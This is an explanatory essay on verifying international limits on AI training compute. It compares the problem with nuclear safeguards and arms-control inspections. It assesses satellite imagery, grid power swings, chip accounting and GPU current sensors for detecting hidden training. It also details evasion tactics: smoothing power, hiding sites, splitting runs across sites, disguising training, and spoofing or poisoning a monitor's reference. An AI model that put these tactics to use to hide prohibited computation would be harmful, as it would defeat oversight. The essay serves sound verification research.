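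The United States never used the missile-counting system. ScienceBlogs' *The mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports that, by Simmons's account, the reason was its cost and not the hidden channel. The episode still shows the risk of accepting a rival's monitoring device, since the host could read every message and find nothing wrong. To close this particular channel, both sides would have to examine the design and choose a signature scheme in which the device cannot select among several valid signatures for a message.

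### Seals, cameras and accounts

The accounts that IAEA inspectors check can cover thousands of containers of uranium or plutonium. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, describes the inventory listing that each plant must prepare, which gives the type, quantity, form and location of all its nuclear material. The agency compares these listings with its own measurements and draws up a material balance:

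material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If no material has been diverted, the result should be zero, apart from measurement error. But in a large plant, that error can be as large as the amount of material needed for a bomb. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as a significant quantity. If a plant processes 800 kilograms a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, a loss of eight kilograms could be mistaken for measurement error.

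Seals and cameras reduce the need to measure containers again. An inspector measures a container, closes it with a uniquely numbered seal, and later checks that the same seal is still there and intact. Cameras record whether anyone moved containers between visits. A seal doesn't help if the operator can take material out through the back of the container or an unreported pipe. Baker notes that inspectors also check the plant's layout against what the state has declared.

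The IAEA missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme until after the Gulf War. Its inspectors had reported no diversion of declared material because the programme largely relied on other material and equipment. When inspectors returned in May 1991, Iraq's list of nuclear sites still left out Tarmiya, Al Sharqat and others it had built for the programme. In June, Iraqi officials denied one team access to sites. Inspectors later found huge magnet poles for calutrons, machines that enrich uranium by separating its isotopes in a magnetic field (IAEA Bulletin, 1992). The Washington Institute counts 30 Iraqi sites with nuclear activity, of which Iraq had declared only the research centre at Tuwaitha.

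Tuwaitha was in some ways the greater embarrassment, because IAEA inspectors had visited it regularly. In *Experiences in Iraq, South Africa and DPRK*, an oral history from the US Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a speaker recalls the lesson that strengthening safeguards made no sense unless the agency had assurance that there were no undeclared activities at sites it already knew.

According to Kelley (2023), who took part in the inspections, South Africa built seven nuclear explosive devices, secretly dismantled them by 1991 and declared the programme in 1993. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty only after giving up the weapons, so the earlier secrecy was not a failure of the IAEA's seals. But the agency then had to check a programme that had already ended, relying largely on records and what South Africans were willing to show it.

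### The reforms after Iraq

Between 1991 and 1993, the IAEA's member states confirmed that the agency had the right and duty to look for undeclared nuclear material as well as check declared material. In 1993 the agency began Programme 93+2, a plan to strengthen safeguards within two years. It could introduce some measures under its existing powers, but the rest required a new legal agreement, as PNNL explains. That agreement became the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board adopted on 15 May 1997, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted*.

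A state that accepts the protocol reports on its whole nuclear fuel cycle, including activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making parts for enrichment machines. Inspectors get access to more places, often at short notice. The reforms also introduced environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces and test the dust for particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles are a natural signature that is very hard for an operator to remove completely.

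The IAEA also checks the declarations against outside information. Krawec describes a database of news reports, scientific papers, commercial announcements and social media posts about nuclear technology, updated twice a day. Software tags each item, and an analyst responsible for the country confirms or discards it. About once a year, the agency compares this information with the state's declarations and its own inspections.

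If all the evidence is consistent, the IAEA can draw a "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in a state remains in peaceful use. By the end of 2020 it had done so for 72 countries, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS*. But states choose whether to accept the Additional Protocol. Iran began applying it provisionally in January 2016 and stopped in February 2021, so the agency lost much of its access in a country it had particular reason to inspect.

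Krawec suggests a similar inventory for AI. Operators would confidentially list the chips, servers, memory and networking equipment in each data centre. Chips would be easier to account for than plutonium, since an inspector can count them exactly and check their serial numbers. However, a correct count would not show what the chips had computed. Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out for now, because no international body has the power to demand such lists.

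### Where agreed signals were reliable

The American and Soviet signals worked best on small numbers of objects large enough to see from space. The US Air Force had 165 B-52Gs to sort into two groups, and the Minuteman field had 1,000 silos. The 20,000 GPUs that could reach the 10^26 FLOP threshold in under four months would fit into a single building, where satellites could not see markings on them.

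The two sides also worked out the signals together. Under SALT II, a joint body called the Standing Consultative Commission was to agree on how to classify bombers and settle ambiguous cases. When only one side was to supply a device, as in the plan for the Minuteman silos, the other had good reason to fear what was inside it.

SALT II relied on remote observation, while later treaties let inspectors approach the weapons. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, START I allowed short-notice visits to check the data each side had declared. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let inspectors take neutron readings. An inspector can catch a false marking that satellites would miss, but only at a site the treaty opens to inspection.

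Satellites were important partly because the inspected party did not control them. SALT II barred each side from interfering with the other's national technical means and from deliberately concealing weapons, and it banned shelters over missile silos that impeded verification. Each superpower could therefore check the other's declarations against its own photographs. The IAEA had no satellites, and before 1991 it made little use of intelligence from national governments. An AI treaty would need a comparable independent check on what operators declare, and for a data centre that check would have to start with what can be observed from outside the building.

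## What a large training run shows to the outside world

The claim that inspectors would find no physical traces of a prohibited computation applies to inspectors already inside a data centre. A verifier outside must first find the data centre and then work out what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly distinguishes between a state secretly misusing a data centre that other states know about and hiding one altogether.

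### The energy of 420 kilotons

Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. Assume that it lasts 100 days, or 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, and that each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. That is about 40 per cent of the peak speed of the H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. The number of chips needed is

5 × 10^26 / (4 × 10^14 × 8.64 × 10^6) ≈ 145,000

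If each chip and its supporting equipment draw 1.4 kilowatts, the site needs about 200 megawatts (MW). Over 100 days it uses about 1.75 × 10^15 joules. A kiloton of TNT releases 4.18 × 10^12 joules, so the run uses about as much energy as 420 kilotons of TNT, nearly three times the limit that Nixon and Brezhnev agreed on for nuclear tests.

The power figure is the least certain of these assumptions. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses a rounder figure of 1 kW each. The example run would draw between 145 and 217 MW on these estimates.

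The data centre takes almost six hours to give off as much energy as a one-kiloton bomb releases in less than a microsecond, so the bomb's power is more than 20 billion times greater. The bomb's heat has no time to escape, so it produces a shock wave. In a data centre, the cooling system removes heat as fast as the chips produce it, so temperatures stay nearly steady and no sudden rise in pressure sends a wave through the ground.

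A steady source is also hard to pick out from its background. The test-ban network's software compares a signal's recent average with its long-term average, and a constant hum raises both equally. The heat is not unusual either, since the sun delivers about 200 MW to 20 hectares of ground at noon.

### Finding the building

A 200 MW data centre is a large industrial site that satellites can photograph. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* lists what analysts look for in images with a resolution of 50 centimetres: a very large hall with a flat, pale roof, as well as electrical substations, neat rows of backup generators, and cooling towers with big round fans on top. Some sites also have gas turbines. A hall of similar size with only trucks around its edges is probably a warehouse.

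Cooling equipment is a good clue because a site that produces more heat needs more of it. Koopmanschap and Barten work out how this clue weakens at smaller sites. They measure size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling equipment | Sites with similar equipment or power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Other data centres, cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills |
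| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of commercial buildings in the US alone |

A data centre of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small would stand out. A data centre of 100 H100-equivalents fits into a 12-metre container.

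Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above 10 MW. They base this on a classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and none below it. They acknowledge that the figure rests on this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. It doubts analysts could find even very large data centres from scratch, because the buildings may look too ordinary. Both could be right, since recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than searching a country for one. Suppose a country has 50,000 large industrial buildings, including 100 data centres, and a classifier recognises all 100 but also wrongly picks out 1 per cent of the rest. Analysts then have about 600 candidates, and five in six are not data centres. They would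 still need other evidence to narrow the list, despite the classifier's perfect score above 10 MW.

Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI data centres, finds sites through news reports, its own earlier research and satellite images, according to its *Methodology*. This works best in countries with a free press and public building permits. In a more closed country, the verifier would depend more on spies. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has urged US intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring AI computing without the other side's help.

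### Construction, purchases and capacity

Satellite images are more useful for tracking construction than for observing a finished building. In April 2025 the company behind a 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete. A satellite image from that month showed that builders had not yet laid all the foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Images taken during construction may also show where the racks of chips will go, which helps analysts estimate capacity.

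In spring 2025, aerial photographs of Colossus, the AI company xAI's data centre in Memphis, showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had been offered permits for 15, an apparent breach of local rules. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines. This is a good precedent for limits on visible objects, but photographs cannot show how many FLOP a data centre performs.

Even the capacity estimates are rough. Researchers who counted the cooling equipment at Colossus put its power at 200 to 500 MW, a range that includes the published figure of 300 MW. Under the example's assumptions, that range corresponds to 5 × 10^26 to 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days. These figures are upper limits, because an image doesn't show how fast the fans are turning or how heavily the chips are being used. A run of exactly 10^26 FLOP would need about 40 MW for 100 days, so it would use only a small part of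 such a site's power.

Customs and bank records may reveal a project before anyone builds it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests looking for chip imports far beyond what a region's declared data centres need, and for unusually large payments to chipmakers. It also notes that a state could evade these checks by buying through shell companies, using older chips or making its own.

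None of this shows what the computers are being used for. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think satellite images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres, let alone training from inference. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the well-documented Nebraska site has the equivalent of 199,000 H100s and 237 MW of computing equipment, more than enough for the example run. It lists Google as the owner and Google DeepMind as the user, but marks the user as "speculative".

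There may also be little time to detect a run. One test of any monitoring method, according to an article in War on the Rocks, is whether it would detect activity soon enough to be useful. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at about a million H100-equivalents. On the same assumptions, the site could complete the example run in about two weeks.

### Heat from a hidden site

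Infrared cameras record the heat that buildings give off. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a working data centre may stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips and cooling run constantly. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, can resolve details as small as 3.5 metres, which should be enough to see hot equipment on a large site. Wasil and colleagues thought such heat would be difficult to mask, but noted that an operator could pump it into a large body of water.

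Teague and colleagues calculated how well that would work for a data centre on the seabed. If a current carries the heat away, the water warms by

temperature rise = P / (c × v × w × d)

Here P is the power, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of water by one degree, v is the speed of the current, and w and d are the width and depth of the water that absorbs the heat. Assuming a width of 100 metres, a depth of 10 metres and a c of 4 × 10^6 joules, a current of 0.17 metres a second keeps the temperature rise from a 200 MW site to 0.3°C, which is no larger than natural variation at the surface. Coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, a 150 MW site could warm the surface by between 0.7 and 2.4°C, so an evader would probably avoid lakes.

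The site's transformers would also hum at 100 or 120 cycles a second, twice the frequency of the electricity supply, and a floating sensor might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometres away. A coastal state's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres offshore, so a foreign government would generally have to place its sensors inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies.

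Teague and colleagues expect construction and repairs to be more revealing than heat or sound. Only about 60 ships lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables such a site would need. Large training runs also break down often, and repair ships visiting a patch of empty sea would attract attention. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours.

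Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a worse hiding place than a mine or an ordinary factory building. Workers at a factory can come and go unnoticed, and chips can arrive in normal deliveries. Verifiers should probably worry more about these land sites, although once running, the sites may be easier to detect than underwater ones.

### Power swings at the grid connection

Electricity records can reveal a large, steady load that hardly falls at night. Other users, such as cryptocurrency mines, have similar loads. The US government has identified 137 of these mines in the United States, some as large as 500 MW. A state would need the utility's cooperation or a spy to see a rival's records, and an operator that generates its own power may not appear in them.

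Training has one physical trace that could distinguish it from most other loads. Thousands of chips work on the same calculation, then pause to exchange results, so their power use falls and rises together. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) includes a power recording from a training job on H100s in which the draw moves repeatedly between high and low levels. Larger drops and jumps occur when a job starts, stops, fails or saves its progress.

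According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), the synchronised power swings in the racks also appear at the substation and the grid connection, and traditional industrial loads do not produce such swings. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) states that inference may cause smaller swings, because an operator can split it among smaller groups of servers that don't need to be synchronised. The same paper notes a lack of real-world data on these fluctuations, so it is too early to treat their size as a reliable way to tell training from inference.

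A large synchronised training run can produce power swings at its grid connection without anyone arranging them, so the claim that training has no natural signature is too strong. A verifier with a meter there might record the swings, and *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) reports research suggesting that they can spread into the wider power system. But some scientific simulations also make thousands of chips pause together, so the swings alone would not prove that a site was training an AI model.

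The larger problem is that operators have good reasons to remove the swings. Sudden changes in load can damage generators, and grid planners have proposed limits on how strongly a data centre's demand may oscillate. Engineers already have several ways to meet such limits:

- *EasyRider* (2026) describes a power supply for each rack, with batteries and filters. When the rack's power fell abruptly by 80 per cent, the grid saw a gradual change over tens of seconds.
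- *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips dummy calculations during pauses. It cost less than 3 per cent of performance, and users could turn it on with a single setting.
- *Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some jobs by a few seconds. If two equal jobs swing exactly half a cycle apart, one rises while the other falls, and the total stays level. This cannot smooth a site that runs only one huge job.

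Smoothing can be incomplete. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) cites a finding that one type of large battery system can offset only 40 to 60 per cent of the fluctuations, depending on the state of the grid. If power at the example site swung by 100 MW, such a battery would leave swings of 40 to 60 MW, which a meter at the grid connection could easily measure. An operator who wanted to hide the swings would combine batteries with the other methods.

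Smoothing a data centre's power draw resembles decoupling in a nuclear test, because it weakens a signal that the activity naturally produces. It costs far less than making the underground cavity that decoupling requires, and an operator can install the equipment openly and truthfully say that the grid company wants it. A treaty could require operators to leave the power swings unsmoothed, but that would put the grid at risk to preserve evidence. Measuring power closer to the chips, before the batteries and filters smooth it, would be more sensible.

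### Inference, reinforcement learning and several sites

Even without smoothing, a verifier would have trouble with operators who mix different kinds of work. *Summary*, from MIRI, an American research institute that wants a halt to the development of more powerful AI, notes that states would need a way to check an operator's claim that its chips only do inference. The operator might serve customers by day and train at night, or use part of a site for each. The heavy exchange of data between chips would help to identify training, but it happens on the data centre's internal network. An eavesdropper outside the building would find only occasional transfers of data and software, which the operator could avoid or disguise.

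Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference because a single run includes both. The model makes many attempts at a task, and a program or another model scores them. The training software then adjusts the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Making the attempts is inference, and it can take up much of the run's computation.

If the attempts account for 80 per cent of the example run, 4 × 10^26 FLOP would look much like work for customers, and only 10^26 would go into scoring the attempts and changing the weights. The operator could make the attempts at one site and update the weights at another. A treaty would therefore have to specify whether the attempts count towards the limit. If they didn't, this run would only just reach a threshold of 10^26. If they did, a verifier would need to know which inference fed back into training, which can't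 be observed from outside the building.

An operator can also spread ordinary training over several sites. This used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange so much data, but Clark (2025) reported in *Import AI 398* that Google DeepMind researchers had found a way to train across separate data centres with about 100 times less bandwidth. If the example run were divided equally among 15 sites, each would need about 9,600 chips and 13.5 MW. With 150 sites, each would need about 960 chips and 1.35 MW, which is comparable to the power draw of a hospital or a large hotel.

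Spreading a training run across more sites makes each building less conspicuous but adds deliveries, contracts and people who might talk. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that several detection methods together would make it highly unlikely that an evader could keep an illicit distributed run secret. That conclusion assumes a pause in AI development under an agreement that MIRI proposes. The reference rule allows AI work to continue, so a secret run could use publicly known data centres where heavy use has a lawful explanation.

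### Counting the missing chips

Since buildings are hard to search for, several researchers would rather follow the chips. MIRI recommends tracking chips more than data centres, partly because many data centres don't train AI. The method resembles the IAEA's material balance for plutonium:

missing chips = chips produced − chips counted at declared sites − chips retired

Suppose manufacturers' records show 20.2 million chips. Inspectors count 19.6 million at declared sites, and owners prove that 400,000 more have broken or been scrapped. That leaves 200,000 unaccounted for. They might be in warehouses, missing from the paperwork or in a secret data centre. If the records are right, no secret data centre can contain more than 200,000 chips. That limit applies wherever the missing chips are, but it is too high to rule out the example run, which needs 145,000.

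Ruling out that run would require a total error below 145,000 chips, or about 0.7 per cent of production. The count at declared sites should add almost no error, so most of it would come from the production records and the claims about broken chips. Even a perfect count at declared data centres would miss chips that never reached them, just as inspections of Iraq's declared nuclear sites did not reveal its undeclared ones.

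Public records do not yet account for enough of the world's advanced AI chips. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. About 1.1 million of the rest are attributed to China, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these and leave roughly a million unaccounted for. A million chips as fast as H100s, all in one place, could complete the example run in about 14 days.

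Even when a chip's owner is known, its location may not be. Public research has traced only about 15 per cent of the world's advanced AI chips to specific data centres, though it deliberately concentrated on the largest sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar share for an earlier count, in which 13 large American sites held about 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents.

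New chips should be easier to track because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. A verifier could compare the business records these companies already keep, since a factory that hid processors would also have to explain where the matching memory went. If states tracked every new chip from the factory, the search for hidden chips would mainly be for those made before the agreement.

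That still requires access to production records in every country that makes advanced chips. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory for the most advanced chips is not feasible today, because such factories are too large and complex. An operator could still underreport the output of a factory it runs openly. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave aside how China and the United States would each check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

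### Why look for computation at all?

The case for tracking computation is that the other main inputs to AI, data and algorithms, are harder to track because people can copy them in seconds and carry them on a small drive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that computing power is easier to detect, measure and restrict, and that few companies control its supply. A government can count chips and stop a shipment, but it has no comparable way to establish that a rival lacks a certain algorithm.

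A count of computation becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can reach the same capability with fewer operations. Suppose, for illustration, that the number needed halves every year. A capability that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP would take about 6 × 10^25 after three years, which is below the 10^26 threshold. The run would need 18,000 chips and 25 MW for 100 days. After seven years it would need about 1,100 chips and 1.6 MW, and could fit in a building that looks ordinary from above.

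States could respond by lowering the threshold, but they would then have to look for smaller sites. The proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training at thresholds ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Under the example's assumptions, a run of 10^27 FLOP would need about 290,000 chips and 400 MW, while a run of 10^24 FLOP would need only 290 chips and 0.4 MW. Satellites might help to enforce the higher limit, but enforcing the lower one would depend almost entirely on controlling chips.

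How much small hidden runs matter depends on the purpose of the agreement. If two states mainly want warning that the other is pulling ahead, such runs may be tolerable, because better algorithms also help developers with far more chips. A secret project with 1,000 chips might only reach what the leading companies had achieved years before. But if the aim is to keep everyone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, a project that gets there years after others still defeats that aim, so the limit has to fall as algorithms improve.

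## Telling training from other work by a chip's power draw

Counting chips limits how much computing a state can hide, but doesn't show what the declared chips are doing. Inspectors had a similar problem under the 1987 US-Soviet Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. They could count the sealed missile canisters at a Soviet base but not tell which missile each one held. The two governments solved this by having inspectors measure a natural signature that could be read only at very close range.

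### Neutrons from a sealed canister

The treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The ban covered the Soviet SS-20, which carried three nuclear warheads, but not the SS-25, which carried one and could fly 10,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union planned to turn some SS-20 bases into SS-25 bases, and the United States worried that an SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, American negotiators argued that only the number of warheads distinguished the two systems.

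The plutonium in a warhead emits fast neutrons, some of which pass through the canister wall. Three warheads produce a different neutron pattern from one. The United States and Soviet Union's *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, of December 1989, gives the procedure for measuring it. The two sides first needed benchmark readings from two missiles of each type, which the American inspectors chose from nine. The detector took readings at 57 points on a grid no more than half a metre below the canister, and at other points above and beside it. The inspectors then had one canister of each type opened to confirm that the benchmark came from the right missile.

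At later inspections the team took readings at up to 14 points on each canister. If every reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark for the SS-25, the permitted missile, the canister passed. If any reading was further off, the Soviet side had to open the canister, and inspectors did not have to prove that it held an SS-20. The team could also choose one canister at each site to be opened, whatever the readings.

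Each side also had to trust the detector. The United States delivered three, and the Soviet Union chose one to buy and had 30 days to examine it. The other two stayed in tamper-proof containers, in a storeroom that neither side could open alone. Soviet experts could partly dismantle a newly delivered detector when they examined it, and the Americans could then test whether it still worked before taking it to a site. The sources disagree about who took the benchmark readings. The memorandum assigns them to the inspected party, with the inspectors watching, but the Federation of American Scientists says the American team took them.

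*Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a 1989 abstract from Sandia National Laboratories, describes this as the treaty's only verification provision that dealt with the missiles' nuclear components. The detectors stayed in use for decades, and Sandia Lab News' *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* reports that inspectors later used them under START and New START to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. By the time Sandia replaced them, its staff were calling retired suppliers for spare parts. Old detectors and benchmarks remain useful for missiles because a missile's neutron output hardly changes, but an old calibration for AI chips would not remain useful.

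### The trace of a training step

A GPU carries out a training step in three phases. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions. In the backward pass, the software works out how a small change to each weight would affect the error in those predictions, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. In the optimizer update, the software changes the weights. Inference consists only of forward passes.

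For the same amount of text, training takes roughly three times as much computation as inference. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can shift the extra energy use in time but cannot avoid it without giving up the training. That is true, but it is of limited help to a verifier, who doesn't know how much text the chip processed. Inference on 3,000 words takes about as much computation as training on 1,000.

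A detector needs to observe how a chip's load changes over time, because a snapshot is not enough to tell training from other work. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 kinds of non-training work on an H100 and measured the ratio of calculation to data moved to and from memory. In 101 of them, the ratio fell within the range typical of training.

The optimizer update mostly moves numbers in and out of memory, so the chip's calculating parts do less and the current dips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that this dip distinguishes training from other work more than any other feature. Nearly all of the signal lies below 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases differ most clearly below 200.

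Reinforcement learning weakens this signature because a sensor on each chip would identify only the part of a run that changes the weights. The part where the model attempts tasks would look like ordinary inference.

### Recognising undisguised training

Two of the 2026 studies tested whether software could tell training from other work after being given labelled examples of each. Both used a random forest, which takes the most common answer from a large set of decision trees.

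Rahman and Tajdari used the sensors built into Nvidia's GPUs, which report nine quantities, including power draw, temperature and memory use. They recorded these once a second during 1,404 runs, about 117 GPU-hours, on nine GPU models ranging from a laptop chip to the B200, a data-centre chip. Given 30 seconds of readings, the forest separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It missed about 1 per cent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work as training. On each GPU model left out of its examples, it was at least 99 per cent accurate.

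Gargiulo and Kulp measured the current from outside the chip by clamping a Rogowski coil, a loop that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the cables feeding a single H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces. These covered 17 openly available language models, each during inference and three kinds of training, and 25 non-AI workloads such as sorting and matrix multiplication. A random forest classifier told training, inference and non-AI work apart with 97 per cent accuracy on models left out of its training data. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55 per cent of the time.

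This is a strong result for one chip, but the inference recordings covered only prefill, the stage in which a model reads its prompt. They left out decoding, in which the model generates its answer piece by piece. A chip serving customers does both, so the accuracy may not carry over to ordinary traffic.

The coil can help to identify training, but it cannot measure the total energy used because it responds only to changes in the current. To check a FLOP threshold, a verifier could instead add up the hours that each chip spent training. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. The parties would still have to agree on the chips' useful speed, which raises the calibration problem again.

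### Training in disguise

An operator who knows about the monitoring can change how it runs training. Both teams tried this, for example by slowing training down, breaking up its regular pattern or mixing it with inference.

Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari improved the disguises and then the detector, ending with 20 families of disguise. Once the detector had been given examples of a disguise, it identified that disguise every time. For a more realistic test, in which the verifier has not thought of the disguise, they left each family out of the examples in turn. Average accuracy was then 92.2 per cent, or 95.2 per cent without the disguises designed by someone who knew the detector's inner workings. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2 per cent for this test, but that is the accuracy across the whole collection.) The detector identified the hardest disguise, which was designed with inside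 knowledge and involved training only a small part of the model amid a lot of inference, 43 per cent of the time.

Gargiulo and Kulp recorded another 680 traces, using four disguises. When they left each disguise out in turn, the detector recognised three of them at least 99 per cent of the time. Detection fell to between 48 and 88 per cent for the fourth, which resembled the disguise that had done best against Rahman and Tajdari. They then added a rule that checks for the brief dip of the optimizer update, which raised detection to at least 98 per cent. Because they wrote this rule after seeing which disguise had beaten their detector, its success is little evidence of how well it would work on a new one. The rule also caused some extra false alarms on ordinary recordings that they had not used to set it.

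Disguising training cut its speed by 28 to 69 per cent in Gargiulo and Kulp's measurements. The 100-day run in the earlier example would then take between 139 and 326 days. To finish on time, the operator would need about 202,000 to 472,000 chips instead of 145,000, and the larger number would be harder to hide. Better disguises might slow training less, and Gargiulo and Kulp list the search for them as future work.

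The disguise that is hardest to detect is also poorly suited to building a new frontier model, because it changes only a small share of the weights. It would be more useful for secretly adapting an existing model. Adaptation usually takes far less computation than the original training, so a 10^26 FLOP threshold would probably not cover it.

Measuring a computer's power at the wall socket can expose disguised training that the GPU's own power sensor misses. Rahman and Tajdari took both measurements on a desktop computer for 49 of their workloads. During ordinary AI and scientific work, the wall reading was 68 to 80 watts higher than the GPU reading. Under several disguises, it was 180 to 230 watts higher, because the disguises kept the computer's main processor busy.

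### Who controls the sensor

Software has to collect the readings from a GPU's built-in sensors, and the data centre's operator controls that software. The operator could report invented numbers, or replay earlier readings from inference while the chip was training. A more accurate detector would not help, because the false readings would still look like inference.

Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their results hold only if nobody can tamper with the readings. They call for hardware that protects and signs the readings, and for protection of the monitoring software. Tampering is less of a problem when a cloud company monitors its customers, because a customer who rents a GPU usually doesn't control the underlying system. Under the reference rule, however, the inspected party may own the whole data centre.

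A coil that belongs to the verifier avoids this weakness. To falsify its readings, the operator has to change the current itself, which means changing the computation and losing speed. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, writes that such signals can be measured without the operator's cooperation. That applies to taking the readings, but somebody first has to open the server and fit the coil around the right cable, and the operator has to leave it there. Gargiulo and Kulp expect the verifier to need physical access and probably continuous monitoring on site. Kimpson assumes that the operator cannot touch the probe.

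INF inspectors could take a reading and leave. START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission later approved detectors that counted neutrons for about 150 seconds at a time. These short readings were enough because a missile remains the same missile after inspectors leave. But a GPU can switch from inference to training in a fraction of a second, so its sensor has to stay in place and the verifier has to protect it between visits.

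The operator would worry about what else the sensor records. Gargiulo and Kulp cite research in which attackers used physical emissions to recover the design and even the weights of neural networks. Gargiulo and Kulp's own detector took ten million samples a second, but it was nearly as accurate when they reduced the rate 256-fold. A treaty could therefore specify a slow sensor, which would probably leak less information. The operator would still want to buy one and take it apart, as the Soviet Union did with the neutron detector.

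### Checking a chip against its declared work

Of the three methods, Kimpson's most resembles the INF procedure. The software learns what the declared work looks like and flags anything different, much as inspectors compared each canister with the SS-25 benchmark. It is given no examples of training.

Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's detector from their published recordings and tried it on new ones. One version flagged every window of declared prefill as training. Another left most prefill alone but completely missed a hidden training run. The comparison is imperfect because the equipment differed somewhat and the rebuilt detector was less accurate than the original even on the original recordings. Still, the results suggest that a detector may behave unpredictably on work absent from the recordings used to build it.

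Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current drawn by one H200, using a small language model with 168 million weights for the workloads. The declared work was prefill, decoding and idling. Kimpson trained the monitoring software on one set of recordings of this work. The software then scored each five-second window for how unusual it was and flagged those above a threshold set from separate recordings. It raised an alarm when it had flagged three out of five successive windows.

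The software flagged at least 99.9 per cent of training windows, including training under five disguises. On a separate test day, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, within declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds, though an alarm was already on when 47 of them began. In 8.8 hours of declared work, the monitor raised one alarm. The tests did not include the disguise that had worked best against the other detectors, or an operator who adapted to this detector.

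An alarm from this monitor means the chip did something undeclared, but not necessarily training. The alarm was on for 99.8 per cent of the time the chip spent on undeclared non-AI work. The monitor also flagged a training run that discarded every change to the weights. INF inspectors could settle a suspicious neutron reading by opening the canister, but a computation may be over before an inspector arrives, so the operator would need records that let the inspector check or repeat the work.

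### A corrupted reference

The method depends entirely on the reference, the two sets of recordings of declared work. If both sets leave out something the operator has declared, the monitor raises false alarms. When neither set included idling, for instance, the alarm was on for 99.97 per cent of the time that the chip was idle. A verifier would notice this at once and could add the missing recordings.

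The monitor can also fail without anyone noticing if the operator trains a model while the verifier is recording, because training then becomes part of what the monitor accepts. Kimpson added 18 windows of training (90 seconds) to the 340 windows of declared work (about half an hour) that set the alarm threshold. The monitor then missed all of the hidden run that most resembled declared work. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so it appeared to be working well.

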